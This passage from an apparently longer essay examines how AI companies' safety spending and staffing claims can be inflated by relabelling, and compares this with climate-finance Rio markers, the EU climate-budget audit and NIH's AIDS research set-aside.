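| Content filters | 30 | 200 | 20% |
| Security | 60 | 260 | 26% |
| Reliability | 80 | 340 | 34% |

With the filters, the company reaches 20%, and with reliability it passes a third. It hasn't started a project or hired anyone.

Each of these additions is plausible, so an outsider would find it hard to object. Human-feedback training does teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, though most of the $120 million may be spent on making answers more helpful. Filters have a stronger claim to count as safety work because their purpose is to prevent harm, but maintaining one is often routine work, not research. The security team may protect the company's payroll as well as protecting the model from theft. "Reliability" can mean either that the model doesn't invent drug doses or that the website stays up.

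Compute is even easier to relabel as safety work, because a safety filter may have to check every answer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If a filter uses a tenth as much compute as the answer it checks, filtering takes about 4 of the 45 percentage points spent serving customers. A company that counted filtering as safety could report 9% instead of 5% without doing more research. The absolute amount of compute it reported for safety would then rise whenever customers asked more questions.

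### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In August 2026 Anthropic said that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. Unlike the relabelling above, this was a transfer of people. Whether it adds to safety spending still depends on the rule used to classify safety work.

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's purpose test, privacy work counts as safety work if it aims to prevent harm from an AI system. Security work counts if it aims to stop someone from stealing a model and using it to cause harm, but not if it aims to keep trade secrets from a competitor. Some reliability work also counts, such as stopping an AI agent from deleting customers' files, but keeping the service online at busy times mostly doesn't.

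An effect test counts nearly all of this work as safety work. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, so better security makes the world somewhat safer whatever the company's reason for improving it. Much of the security and privacy work would also pass the differential test, because it doesn't change the model's abilities, but reliability work that makes answers more accurate might not.

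This work does less well on the counterfactual test. Business customers insist on security, privacy and a service that works, so Anthropic would have done a lot of it even if nobody had cared about the dangers of AI. Moving engineers from product work presumably meant fewer new features, which shows that managers valued the new work more than those features, but their reasons could have been commercial.

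Tests that classify safety research by topic give different results. Strauss and colleagues counted work that makes models more reliable as safety research, and Silva and Oduro classified privacy papers as ethics. OpenAI's 2023 pledge would exclude almost all of this work because it isn't research on aligning superintelligence. A company with 300 safety staff could announce a 50% increase by counting 150 transferred engineers in full, but the strictest rules would give no increase.

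### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute asks the most direct public question about safety staff in a survey for the AI Safety Index. It asks companies how many full-time technical staff work in teams focused mainly on safety research. It tells them to count each person once, by primary team, and to distinguish "immediate product safety" (such as human-feedback training, jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers) from "forward-looking/fundamental research" (such as model organisms and interpretability). A reader could use that distinction to remove most of the doubtful lines from the table above.

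Most of the companies haven't supplied headcounts. In the summer 2026 edition, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave one, "10+". OpenAI instead listed eight subteams and projects and named the two people in charge, Anthropic listed areas such as interpretability and safeguards, and Meta named its teams. Google DeepMind has no published answer to this question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that four other companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't return the survey.

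In the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical staff across three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training. In 2026 it listed only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. The company may have cut its safety staff, or it may have stopped counting the people who train its chatbot. The number also may not have fallen, since the 2026 figure of "10+" has no upper limit.

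Anthropic has disclosed more about compute. Gan reports that the company estimated safety's share of its research compute at about 6%, using best-effort labels for a single week. That is a small sample, and usage could vary from week to week. If a safety team used 12% of research compute one week for a large experiment and 2% in each of the next three, its average would be 4.5%, but a one-week estimate would be either 12% or 2%.

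The 6% is also a share of research compute, not total compute. Gan cites an outside estimate that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, which would put safety at roughly 3.6% of the total. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives only a limit: paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more covers research and model development, but also free users and the company's own use of its models.

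OpenAI has made a newer and much larger pledge, this time of money. In its 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, it said that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to technical solutions to "AI resilience". The foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within twelve months of March 2026, with resilience as a core focus. OpenAI's answer doesn't say how either sum would be divided between the two areas. Its examples of resilience work include independent testing, industry standards and foundational safety research, and it links the standards to an institute for young people's safety. All of this could reduce harm, but the foundation could meet the full pledge while spending most of the money on medicine, so the $25 billion figure is a poor guide to how much safety research will receive.

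Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies' transparency about foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT) declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor would first need a written definition, fixed before the company calculates its figure. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows the problems that arise without one. The definition would have to specify whether the total is compute or money, whether it is the amount secured or the amount used, and whether it is this year's or 2023's. It would also have to specify which work is eligible, including whether running a filter counts as "research". If the company later changed the definition, the auditor would need the old figure recalculated under the new one. Otherwise, Z.ai's change from three teams to one would look like a change in staffing.

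For people, the only records needed would often be a team's brief and a list of who worked in it, especially with the survey's rule of counting each person once. Compute needs a label on each job, applied when someone submits it and kept for the whole year. Anthropic doesn't seem to keep its accounts this way. According to its registration statement, as quoted by Gan, it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This makes business sense because the same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next. But an auditor who arrived at the end of the year would have to reconstruct the labels from people's memories.

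The company needs a rule for counting work that serves both safety and products. It could assign each job entirely to its main purpose or count a fixed fraction of it, as climate budgets do, but it has to treat similar jobs alike. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so that the safety and product teams don't both count all of the same training run.

Gan's model gives a reason to record whether safety work also advances capability. He asks how much a regulator would lose by fixing the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. In one of his main cases, the worst loss is a 5.9 percentage point increase in the risk of catastrophe. Knowing in advance whether safety work speeds up capability would remove the whole loss, while knowing whether safety work is unusually unproductive would remove none of it. The numbers come from an assumed scenario in which catastrophe is 75%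 likely if development goes at full speed, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, customers lose less when safety work advances capability, so an informed regulator would demand more of that work, whereas the differential test would give the company less credit for it.

Finally, the auditor needs access to the project plans and the people who wrote them. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell from outside whether a job is training a model or serving users. That would help separate research from customer service, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Two jobs could train the same model on the same chips, one to study deception and the other to improve sales.

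Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. By Gan's account, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors are to assess those controls, and a board committee is to oversee the results. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, so an auditor could approve a company's controls whether it spends 1% of its compute on safety or 30%.

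Such a pledge is also voluntary, and companies have gone back on voluntary promises before. According to Axios, reviewers for the 2026 index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at specified danger levels.

For a model already in use, auditing the controls is probably more useful than auditing the spending, because a monitor's cost doesn't show whether it catches a misbehaving agent. Spending matters more where there is no control to inspect yet, as with the problem OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve.

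## Climate spending: what happened when secondary benefits were counted

A government that pledges part of its budget to climate change faces much the same problem as a company that pledges part of its compute to safety. Much of the spending that helps has another main purpose, such as building railways or supporting farmers, so somebody has to decide how much of it to count. Rich countries agreed on a way to label climate-related foreign aid in 1998, and the European Union later adapted it for its own budget. Outsiders have since rechecked both sets of figures.

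### How the Rio markers work

Aid donors report their projects to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and score each project on whether it pursues certain environmental objectives. These scores are called the Rio markers, after the treaties that came out of the 1992 Rio summit. The two climate markers cover mitigation (limiting greenhouse gases) and, since 2009, adaptation (coping with the effects of a changing climate).

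The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the people who do the scoring, gives these definitions:

- **Principal (2):** the objective is fundamental to the project, which "would not have been funded but for that objective".
- **Significant (1):** the project has other main objectives, but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with this one.
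- **Not targeted (0):** someone examined the project and found that it doesn't pursue the objective in any significant way.

Donors leave the field blank if nobody has assessed the project.

This is a purpose test, because donors are supposed to go by a project's stated objectives and not primarily by its results or its "possible positive side-effects". The adaptation marker applies if a donor helps a health system cope with the extra malaria that climate change brings, but not if the donor pays for the same clinics to treat the same diseases and the documents don't mention climate change.

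The definitions also contain two counterfactual tests. A principal score depends on whether the donor would have funded the project without the climate objective, and a significant score depends on whether the donor would have designed it the same way. A reviewer can check the second more easily, by looking for a feature that the objective explains. The OECD lists features that usually aren't enough for a significant score, such as obeying local environmental law, fitting efficient lights, or putting plants on a school roof during a refit.

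The system doesn't rely on purpose alone, though. A project that falls entirely within the biodiversity sector automatically gets a principal score for biodiversity, based on its topic. The guidance also excludes the most carbon-intensive activities, such as oil and gas production, from the mitigation marker, even when they are part of an effort to cut emissions.

### Turning scores into money

A marker applies to the whole cost of a project, so the OECD calls the data descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. But rich countries have promised poorer ones specific sums for climate action, and they need a figure to report to the United Nations. Most calculate it by multiplying each project's cost by a coefficient that depends on the project's score.

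Thirty donors described their methods for the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024). Twenty mainly used fixed coefficients, six used more detailed methods, and four didn't start from the markers at all. These are some of the fixed coefficients:

| Donor | Principal | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100% | 30% |
| EU, Ireland, Norway, Sweden | 100% | 40% |
| Austria, Germany, Japan, Spain | 100% | 50% |
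| Switzerland | 85% | 50% |
| Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 100% | 100% |

Almost all donors count a project's full cost as climate finance when climate is its main purpose, but they differ widely in how much they count when climate is a secondary purpose (scored "significant"). If Canada and Poland funded identical projects with this score, Poland would report more than three times as much climate finance.

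Figures from donors that assess projects individually give some idea of which coefficient is realistic. The French development agency first estimates what share of a project concerns climate, then derives the score from that share. Among its projects with a significant score, the most common shares were 22% for adaptation and 23% for mitigation. Other French agencies count a flat 40%. Finland's most common figures for such projects were 20% and 10%. The Netherlands normally counts 40%, but when it assessed some of its larger programmes individually, it arrived at between 1% and 27%. The comparison is rough because these donors fund different projects, but it suggests that 40% or 50% is high for a typical secondary purpose.

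The choice also affects estimates of the total. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, an analysis of aid reporting, assumes a coefficient of 40% and finds that climate finance from countries' own aid programmes rose from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022. Donors also assessed a larger share of their aid over that period, so some of the increase may have come from scoring previously unscored projects.

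### A road with larger drains

Suppose a donor pays $100 million for a road. The engineers expect climate change to bring heavier rain, so they specify larger drains, which add $8 million to the cost. Climate could be a significant objective of the project, because the engineers changed the design, but it isn't the principal one, since the road isn't being built for its drains.

| Coefficient | Climate finance reported | Compared with the cost of the larger drains |
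|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | Nothing counted |
| 40% | $40 million | 5 times |
| 100% | $100 million | 12.5 times |

The donor would report nothing if it regarded the drains as ordinary good engineering, $8 million under the French agency's method, $40 million under Norway's practice, and $100 million under Poland's. The $40 million figure uses the same 40% coefficient that gave the imaginary laboratory 12 units of safety spending for its accuracy research.

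A fixed 40% can still be right on average. If the donor's only other project costs $100 million and $72 million of that is for climate adaptation, the donor's true climate spending across both projects is $80 million, the same as the coefficient gives. But donors know the coefficient in advance, so they have a reason to add cheap climate features to expensive projects. A donor with ten such roads would report $400 million in climate spending when only $80 million went to drains.

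The score also depends heavily on what the project documents say. If they mention only the rainy season, the same drains score 0, so a few paragraphs about the changing climate add $40 million to the statistics. The OECD recommends that donors describe the climate risk with evidence, state that they intend to address it, and link it to specific measures. But a donor that had always planned to install the larger drains could probably still write all of that afterwards.

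### Rechecking the donors' scores

In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2010), Axel and Katharina Michaelowa of the University of Zurich compared the donors' scores with the projects' descriptions. The working paper, which the journal *World Development* published in 2011, covered all 636,962 projects that a database listed for 21 donors from 1995 to 2008. The donors had marked 10,414 of them as relevant to climate.

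The researchers began with a keyword search, which found more than 30,000 projects that might concern mitigation and more than 50,000 that might concern adaptation. They checked these by hand and rejected most of them because the keywords appeared in unrelated contexts. Finally, they rechecked 8,854 projects that donors had marked but that weren't on their own list, in case the search had missed any.

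| Projects that donors had marked | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly related to mitigation or adaptation | 4,321 | 41% |
| Description too thin to tell | 2,867 | 28% |
| Clearly unrelated | 3,226 | 31% |

The error rate for marked projects was therefore at least 31%, or 59% if none of the unclear projects qualified. The marker officially covered only mitigation at the time, and just 27% of the marked projects clearly met that standard. The marked projects included New Zealand aid for tobacco control, a Belgian film festival, and a Belgian project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

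Error rates varied widely between donors. The Netherlands had wrongly marked about 21% of the projects it had assessed, and Japan about 0.1%, although Japan's project descriptions were often too short to check.

Some of the errors look like confusion or haste. Many officials seem to have thought that the marker covered adaptation, or anything to do with the environment. The United States applied it to virtually all its wildlife protection projects. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa also suspected a political motive. A government that wants to please voters who care about the climate can cut other spending to fund more climate projects, or it can relabel existing projects without spending more, which is hard to detect. They tested whether donors' scores varied with factors unrelated to a project's content, such as voters' concern about global warming, green parties' seats in parliament, and press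 coverage of climate change. They concluded that political factors had systematically influenced the scores, along with misunderstanding and carelessness. Germanwatch, a German environmental organization, suggested similar reasons for errors in the newer adaptation marker, including politically motivated scores and unclear definitions.

Political inflation can't explain all the discrepancies, because donors also left 12,238 climate-related projects unmarked. Most of these concerned adaptation, which the marker didn't yet cover, but 3,254 concerned mitigation, more than half of all the mitigation projects the researchers identified. Some of these omissions may have been correct under the OECD's rule, because the researchers looked for relevant content, and a project can cut emissions without having that as an objective.

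*Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance* (Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli, 2022) automated the rechecking with a machine-learning classifier trained to recognize climate projects. Out of 2.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2019, the classifier identified 82,023 climate projects (about 3%), worth $80 billion. The paper concluded that real climate finance may be much lower than estimates based on the Rio markers. Donors' targets don't influence a classifier, and it applies the same criteria to every donor, which removes the political motive. But it can still make mistakes, and it is another test of content, so a gap between its total and the donors' doesn't show how often donors misstated their purpose.

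### The EU's 20% target

The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. In 2021 the European Commission, which runs the budget, reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) put the true figure at around €144 billion, or 13%.

The Commission adapted the Rio markers but changed what they measured. The OECD's scores depend on the donor's purpose, whereas the Commission's coefficients of 0%, 40% and 100% depend on how much it expects the spending to contribute to climate objectives. This difference is easy to miss because both systems use the word "significant". The OECD uses it for a secondary purpose, which many donors count at 40%, while the EU uses it for a contribution that counts at 100%.

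The auditors kept the Commission's three coefficients and reconsidered which one each kind of spending deserved, using earlier audits, published research and samples of projects. They describe their figures as indicative. Seven items account for nearly all the difference:

| Spending (€ billion) | Commission | Auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farm payments | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Farms in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 0 | 16.1 |
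| Village renewal and local development | 11.6 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Agri-environment-climate measures | 15.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Railways | 15.3 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Electricity networks | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 129.5 | 127.5 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **216** | **144** | **72** |

Farming and rural development make up more than 80% of the difference. Ordinary farm payments show how the Commission arrived at its numbers. Farmers can lose part of these payments if they break certain rules, some of which protect the soil. The Commission took 20% of the money to represent the possible penalty and gave it a coefficient of 40%, so it counted 8% of the total as climate spending. The auditors answered that actual penalties were well below 20%, that small farmers were exempt, and that some countries may have written the rules to match what farmers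 already did. They also thought a contribution of 8% should round down to zero.

The village projects had less to do with climate action. The auditors sampled 17 basic-services and village-renewal projects. Two had a link to climate action, and ten were for local roads, which probably do the climate more harm than good. Payments to keep people farming in areas such as mountains can prevent wildfires on abandoned land, but they also sustain farming emissions and stop forests from growing back.

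For railways, the auditors objected mainly to inconsistency. The Commission counted rail projects at 100% under one fund and 40% under others. It got the 100% by retroactively applying the next budget's coefficients, which raised that fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the EU would have reported about 19% and missed its 20% target. An auditor should be suspicious when an organization changes its method and the change decides whether it kept its promise, though this doesn't prove that the Commission rescored the projects to reach the target.

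The €144 billion doesn't measure what the spending achieved either. It includes €28 billion of "greening" payments, which the auditors kept because the law behind them mentions climate objectives. Studies had found that these payments changed farming practices on only 2–5% of farmland. The auditors also didn't subtract spending that raised emissions, because the Commission's method had no way to record it. The French government, by contrast, rates its national budget on a scale from −1 for harmful spending to 3 for the most helpful. Its 2020 report rated 6.6% of spending as favourable and 1.7% as unfavourable.

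### The Commission's side

The European Commission's *Dépenses climatiques du budget 2014-2020 de l'UE* contains its formal replies to the audit, on both the method and the individual programmes. The Commission had already answered some of these criticisms after earlier audits, and the European Court of Auditors reprinted those answers in 2022. In 2016, the auditors had asked the Commission to correct overestimates in the rural development fund by reviewing the coefficients. The Commission partly agreed, but said the method had to stay stable until the end of the budget period to keep the figures predictable and consistent.

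It has a point, since figures from different years are hard to compare if the coefficients keep changing. But the retroactive change for railways was also a change of method, and it raised the total.

The Commission also defends its method on the grounds that it takes little work to apply. It rejected another 2016 recommendation, to monitor the results of climate spending, because this would have meant more administrative work for national governments. It also refused to collect separate data on mitigation and adaptation, saying that the extra burden was unclear. A fixed coefficient does save a lot of work, since the Commission can multiply an entire budget line by 40%, while the French agency has to estimate the climate share of each road.

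### The rule and the scorer

Aid donors used the OECD's rule, which was about purpose, and the Commission used one about expected effects. Both rules produced inflated figures, and in both cases the organization that wanted a high figure also chose the scores. Switching to the OECD's rule would therefore not have been enough to fix the EU's total. The payments to mountain farmers would have been harder to count, since the relevant part of the rural development fund had no stated climate objective. But the greening payments would still have counted, and officials could have added a climate objective to the documents for other programmes.

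The same applies to a company that counts only research whose purpose is safety, if its own staff write the project descriptions and assign the purposes. A better definition gives outsiders a standard for judging the staff's decisions, but someone still has to check them.

According to Development Initiatives, some aid agencies have the markers checked against the OECD's instructions by statisticians or consultants who neither have to meet the politicians' climate finance targets nor answer to anyone who does. Denmark's national auditor and Britain's aid watchdog have also examined their countries' figures. None of the recoding studies compares donors that have such reviewers with donors that don't, so it is hard to say how much the reviewers help.

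Independent scorers also need good records. Michaelowa and Michaelowa had no target to meet, but they couldn't classify 28% of the marked projects, because the donors had written so little about them.

### The rules in 2026

The OECD's current handbook, issued in May 2026, uses climate definitions from 2021, and the scores still depend on purpose. The handbook encourages but doesn't require donors to include indicators that track progress towards the climate objective. Such indicators would be some evidence that the objective is real. Donors still choose their own coefficients.

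For 2021–2027, the EU raised its target for climate spending from 20% to 30% of its budget. The Commission kept its method but adjusted some coefficients, particularly for farming and regional development. The European Court of Auditors thought most of the old problems remained. It asked the Commission to treat similar projects alike and report harmful spending by June 2025, and to base its figures for farming on scientific evidence by June 2026.

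The OECD now says it checks donors' scores both automatically and manually, and that project titles and descriptions are also used to train and run AI models. Staff send a project back to the donor if its title and description show no clear link to the environmental objective. This check should catch a film festival, but probably not an ordinary road project whose description convincingly discusses rainfall.

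## Health research: coding the aim of a grant and policing a reserved budget

Many aid donors count a fixed share of a project's cost when climate is only a secondary aim. Statisticians who classify government research mostly avoid having to choose such a share by giving each project one main objective. They follow the Frascati Manual, an international handbook on research statistics, whose chapter on budgets, the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), sorts spending into 14 categories, such as health, energy and defence.

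### One main objective

The manual classifies research by its purpose rather than its content. If a defence ministry funds fuel cell research to power equipment in remote, hostile places, the whole cost counts as defence research, even though the researchers work on energy. A project with several purposes is classified by its main one. If a government funds an aircraft mainly for military reasons, but also to encourage exports and help civil aviation, all the money is counted as defence in the international figures.

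Countries can also record secondary objectives, which lets analysts check how much a result depends on the main-objective rule. The OECD warns that people comparing such figures may fail to account for projects with more than one objective.

Statisticians take a project's objective from its funder, because researchers are the least likely to be able to supply it. Statisticians also work from budgets, so their figures show what a government meant to pay for. If a government funds fuel cell research for defence and the cells end up in ambulances, the money still counts as defence research.

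The drawback is that small objectives go uncounted. If a government runs ten defence projects of equal size and spends a tenth of each on civil aviation, the figures record no spending on civil aviation, although it received as much money as one whole project.

### How British funders code a grant

British health funders have used their own scheme, the Health Research Classification System, since 2004. Each award gets at least one code for the area of health and at least one for the type of research, from basic biology to the running of health services. Scotland's Chief Scientist Office says the scheme is meant to give a broad strategic overview of funding.

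The coding relies on short texts. Funders coded the health areas by hand until 2018, when they switched to software that uses public titles and abstracts, according to *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*, a study of one British funding scheme. In Norway, advisers at the Research Council of Norway and an outside consultant coded projects from their scientific abstracts. The British Heart Foundation's *Classification of research* asks applicants to do part of the coding themselves by choosing the one activity code that best describes their project.

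A project rarely gets a health code just because its results might later be useful for health. *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?*, a guide from the research database Dimensions, whose developers trained software to reproduce the codes, explains that the threshold is fairly high. If a grant has a code for an area of health, that area is usually its main focus.

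An award can still have up to five health codes, and its cost is divided equally between them, however much each one matters to the project. Agreement between coders is therefore important, because adding a fifth code to a grant, for example, cuts the share of each of the other four areas from 25% to 20%. The switch to software could have a similar effect on the national totals, so a change in cancer funding around 2018 may be partly due to the change in coding.

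### A grant for basic immunology

Suppose an immunologist gets £1 million to find out what makes white blood cells in healthy mice stop attacking. She ends her abstract by saying that the results might one day help cancer patients.

A British coder would probably classify this as underpinning research on normal biology and put the full £1 million under the immune system. Cancer would get nothing, because nobody on the project is studying cancer. The hope in the last sentence is about what other people might do later, though it may be sincere and may come true.

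Now suppose she adds a £100,000 experiment on tumours. If the coder counts cancer as a second focus, the equal split assigns it £500,000, five times the cost of the experiment. Otherwise, cancer gets nothing. Like a fixed climate coefficient, the equal split may be about right on average, but it is a poor basis for auditing a single project.

Under the Frascati rule, the classification of research depends on who funds it. If a health ministry funds a researcher to improve health, the money counts as health research, but if she does the same experiments on her university's general government grant, it counts as the general advancement of knowledge.

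### The 10% reserved for AIDS

These classifications describe money that funders have already decided to spend. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a grant's label also determined which budget could fund it. In the early 1990s, NIH leaders and members of Congress informally agreed that about 10% of the agency's budget would go to AIDS research. By 2015, that share came to $3 billion a year.

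NIH has separate institutes for fields such as cancer, mental health and heart disease. *What does a disease deserve?*, a feature in *Science* (Kaiser, 2015), reports that institutes not focused mainly on infectious diseases distributed about half the AIDS money. Each institute had to spend its allocation on AIDS, so it had a reason to look far afield for projects or to accept weaker ones. In 2012 the heart, lung and blood institute funded 42% of its AIDS proposals and 18% of the rest. The AIDS proposals may have been better, but the same gap would appear if the institute had more AIDS money than good AIDS projects.

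Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research* reported that some institutes had stretched the definition of HIV research, and that some scientists didn't know AIDS money was paying for their work. Those projects would count as HIV research if purpose were judged by the funder's label, but not if it were judged by the researcher's intentions. A funder's label is weak evidence of purpose when the funder has a quota to fill.

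### What the reviewers found

In 2014 NIH's Office of AIDS Research began checking the whole portfolio grant by grant. According to COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014), the office's director, Jack Whitescarver, said that one of the biggest difficulties was deciding which basic science was relevant to AIDS. Institutes also coded their projects inconsistently. A working group recommended that the office develop criteria for what counted as AIDS research, about two decades after NIH started reserving money for it.

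In a pilot analysis, 15% of the grants didn't mention HIV or AIDS in the title or abstract, which Kaiser took to suggest that they were only remotely connected to the disease. That is a reasonable warning sign, but a keyword check can miss relevant grants and accept irrelevant ones. A study of a protein that HIV uses to enter cells might not name the virus, and an applicant studying something else might name it only to qualify for the money.

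NIH published new guidelines in August 2015 that sorted projects into three levels of priority:

- **High:** work on vaccines, better treatments, a cure and diseases associated with HIV, along with basic research on HIV itself.
- **Medium:** projects in which HIV is a "meaningful component", or which add to knowledge about it.
- **Low:** projects such as immunology of general relevance, or studies of risky behaviour in which HIV is "just mentioned as potentially relevant".

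AIDS money could no longer pay for low-priority work, including the hypothetical immunologist's project. Robert Eisinger, by then the office's acting director, stressed that the guidelines covered a project's eligibility for AIDS money, not its scientific merit.

His office then applied them to projects due for renewal in the 2016 financial year:

| Projects | Reviewed | Low priority | Share | Cost of low-priority projects |
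|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to outside researchers | 832 | 242 | 29% | $65 million |
| Projects in NIH's own laboratories | 56 | 26 | 46% | $6.6 million |

The shares here are calculated from the counts. Science gives the first as "about 20%", which doesn't match its own numbers. The low-priority grants accounted for 16% of the grant money under review, so they were smaller than average. If later reviews found the same proportion, the total could exceed $400 million.

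NIH's institutes had awarded these AIDS grants before the guidelines existed, and "low priority" covers both work with no real connection to HIV and work that NIH wanted to pay for in another way. Research on tuberculosis, for instance, can matter a great deal to people with HIV. The results therefore don't show that NIH had mislabelled 29% of its AIDS grants, and the percentages aren't comparable to the error rates that Michaelowa and Michaelowa found in climate aid.

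### The end of the fixed share

NIH announced in December 2015 that it would stop reserving 10% of its budget for AIDS research. Its director, Francis Collins, said that no other disease received a set proportion and that the case for keeping one for AIDS was "not a defensible one". Loose labelling was part of the reason, but deaths attributed to HIV in the United States had also fallen from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, and members of Congress were asking why heart disease and Alzheimer's disease got so much less in proportion to the harm they cause.

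AIDS research kept its separate budget because a 1993 law requires one. The total was still $3.0 billion in 2016, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Trans-NIH HIV/AIDS Research Budget*. Institutes still had money they could spend only on AIDS, but loosely labelling projects as AIDS research had become riskier. The office made its review annual, and the money from rejected projects went into a common pool for which all the institutes could compete, so an institute that filled its allocation with marginal projects could lose money to one with better projects.

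For projects that were only partly about AIDS, NIH adopted a standard scale, which Eisinger (2015), in *Update on the Office of AIDS Research*, presented to an advisory council:

| Part of the project that concerns AIDS | Part of the cost charged to AIDS money |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0% |
| 10–25% | 25% |
| 26–50% | 50% |
| 51–75% | 75% |
| 76–100% | 100% |

This follows a project's content much more closely than a single coefficient does, but the scale rounds up everywhere except at the bottom. If projects of equal cost were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, NIH would charge about 60% of their cost to AIDS instead of the true 50%. The steps also give applicants an incentive to get just past a threshold. Raising the AIDS part of a $1 million project from 25% to 26% doubles the AIDS money it can receive, from $250,000 to $500,000.

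### The case for broad basic research

Advocates for AIDS research answered that its successes had depended on basic science. Treatment Action Group's *Countering Threats to AIDS Research at NIH* (2016) warned that losing the 10% could badly affect the "foundational science" that had led to new treatments. Walensky and Auerbach (2015), in *Focusing National Institutes of Health HIV/AIDS Research for Maximum Population Impact*, explained that basic science had shown how HIV works and causes disease. It had also identified the targets for the drugs that now control the virus, and doctors had 28 approved HIV drugs by then.

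That is a strong argument for basic research on HIV, which the guidelines gave high priority anyway. It is a weaker argument for spending AIDS money on general immunology, because Walensky and Auerbach don't separate discoveries made by studying HIV from discoveries made for other reasons.

Eisinger inadvertently gave the defenders better evidence. He credited recent progress towards a vaccine and a cure to advances in immunology, virology, genomics and structural biology, but later in the same presentation he listed basic immunology "of general relevance" as low priority. Much of that progress may have come from HIV projects in those fields. Still, nobody in 1990 could have reliably predicted which immunology would matter, and a strict relevance rule would have excluded some of the work that did.

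Eisinger also defended AIDS spending by citing its "crossover benefits" for other diseases, such as new drugs for hepatitis B. These benefits are a reason to value AIDS research, but classifying grants by them would justify listing some AIDS grants as hepatitis research, which is the opposite of listing general immunology as AIDS research.

I think NIH's answer to the defenders was good, at least in principle. Researchers with excellent low-priority projects could still apply for ordinary NIH money, as Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research* told the center's researchers. The immunologist would have to compete with everyone else, and the competition might be stiffer, but she wouldn't have to pretend her project was about AIDS.

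The first year's figures don't show a collapse in basic science either. The part of the AIDS budget that covers basic research, health disparities and training rose from $650 million in 2015 to $684 million in 2016. Spending on basic research alone could still have fallen, because these figures combine all three.

### Counting one grant under several headings

NIH also publishes its spending by disease and research area, using software to match grant text to categories. Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Research, Condition and Disease Classification (RCDC)* counts 237 categories and explains that they reflect what Congress has historically asked about, not a systematic division of medicine. They range in breadth from neuroscience to a single rare disease. NIH counts a grant's full cost under every category it matches, so the category totals add up to far more than the budget.

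Suppose an institute funds three projects at $1 million each. One tests an HIV drug, one studies heart disease in people with HIV, and one is the immunologist's, with its closing remark about cancer. Suppose also that the software accepts that remark as a match. The totals, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Heading | Main aim only | Equal split | Full cost under every heading |
|---|---|---|---|
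| HIV | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Heart disease | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Immunology | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **5** |

The last column suits a member of Congress who wants to know how much research has some bearing on heart disease, since that total should include the second project even though it also concerns HIV. The column is useless for dividing up a budget and misleading when read as shares of one, because HIV appears to get two thirds of the institute's money and the other three headings a third each.

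A single main aim works better for deciding which budget should pay, and it prevents double counting, but it leaves out secondary work. The equal split keeps the total right and shows some of that work, but its proportions are made up. NIH's scale for AIDS grants estimates the proportions, which requires someone to read each project.

Sometimes a research question can't be answered with existing codes. UKPRP (2021), a British partnership that funds research on preventing disease, wanted a baseline for prevention spending in 2018. The national system wasn't designed for such detailed analysis, so the partnership applied a new set of codes to the same awards. The NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Protocol for Coding Abstracts Using the ODP Prevention Taxonomy* (2022) serves a similar purpose in the United States. Its coders use each project's title, abstract and statement of public health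 relevance.
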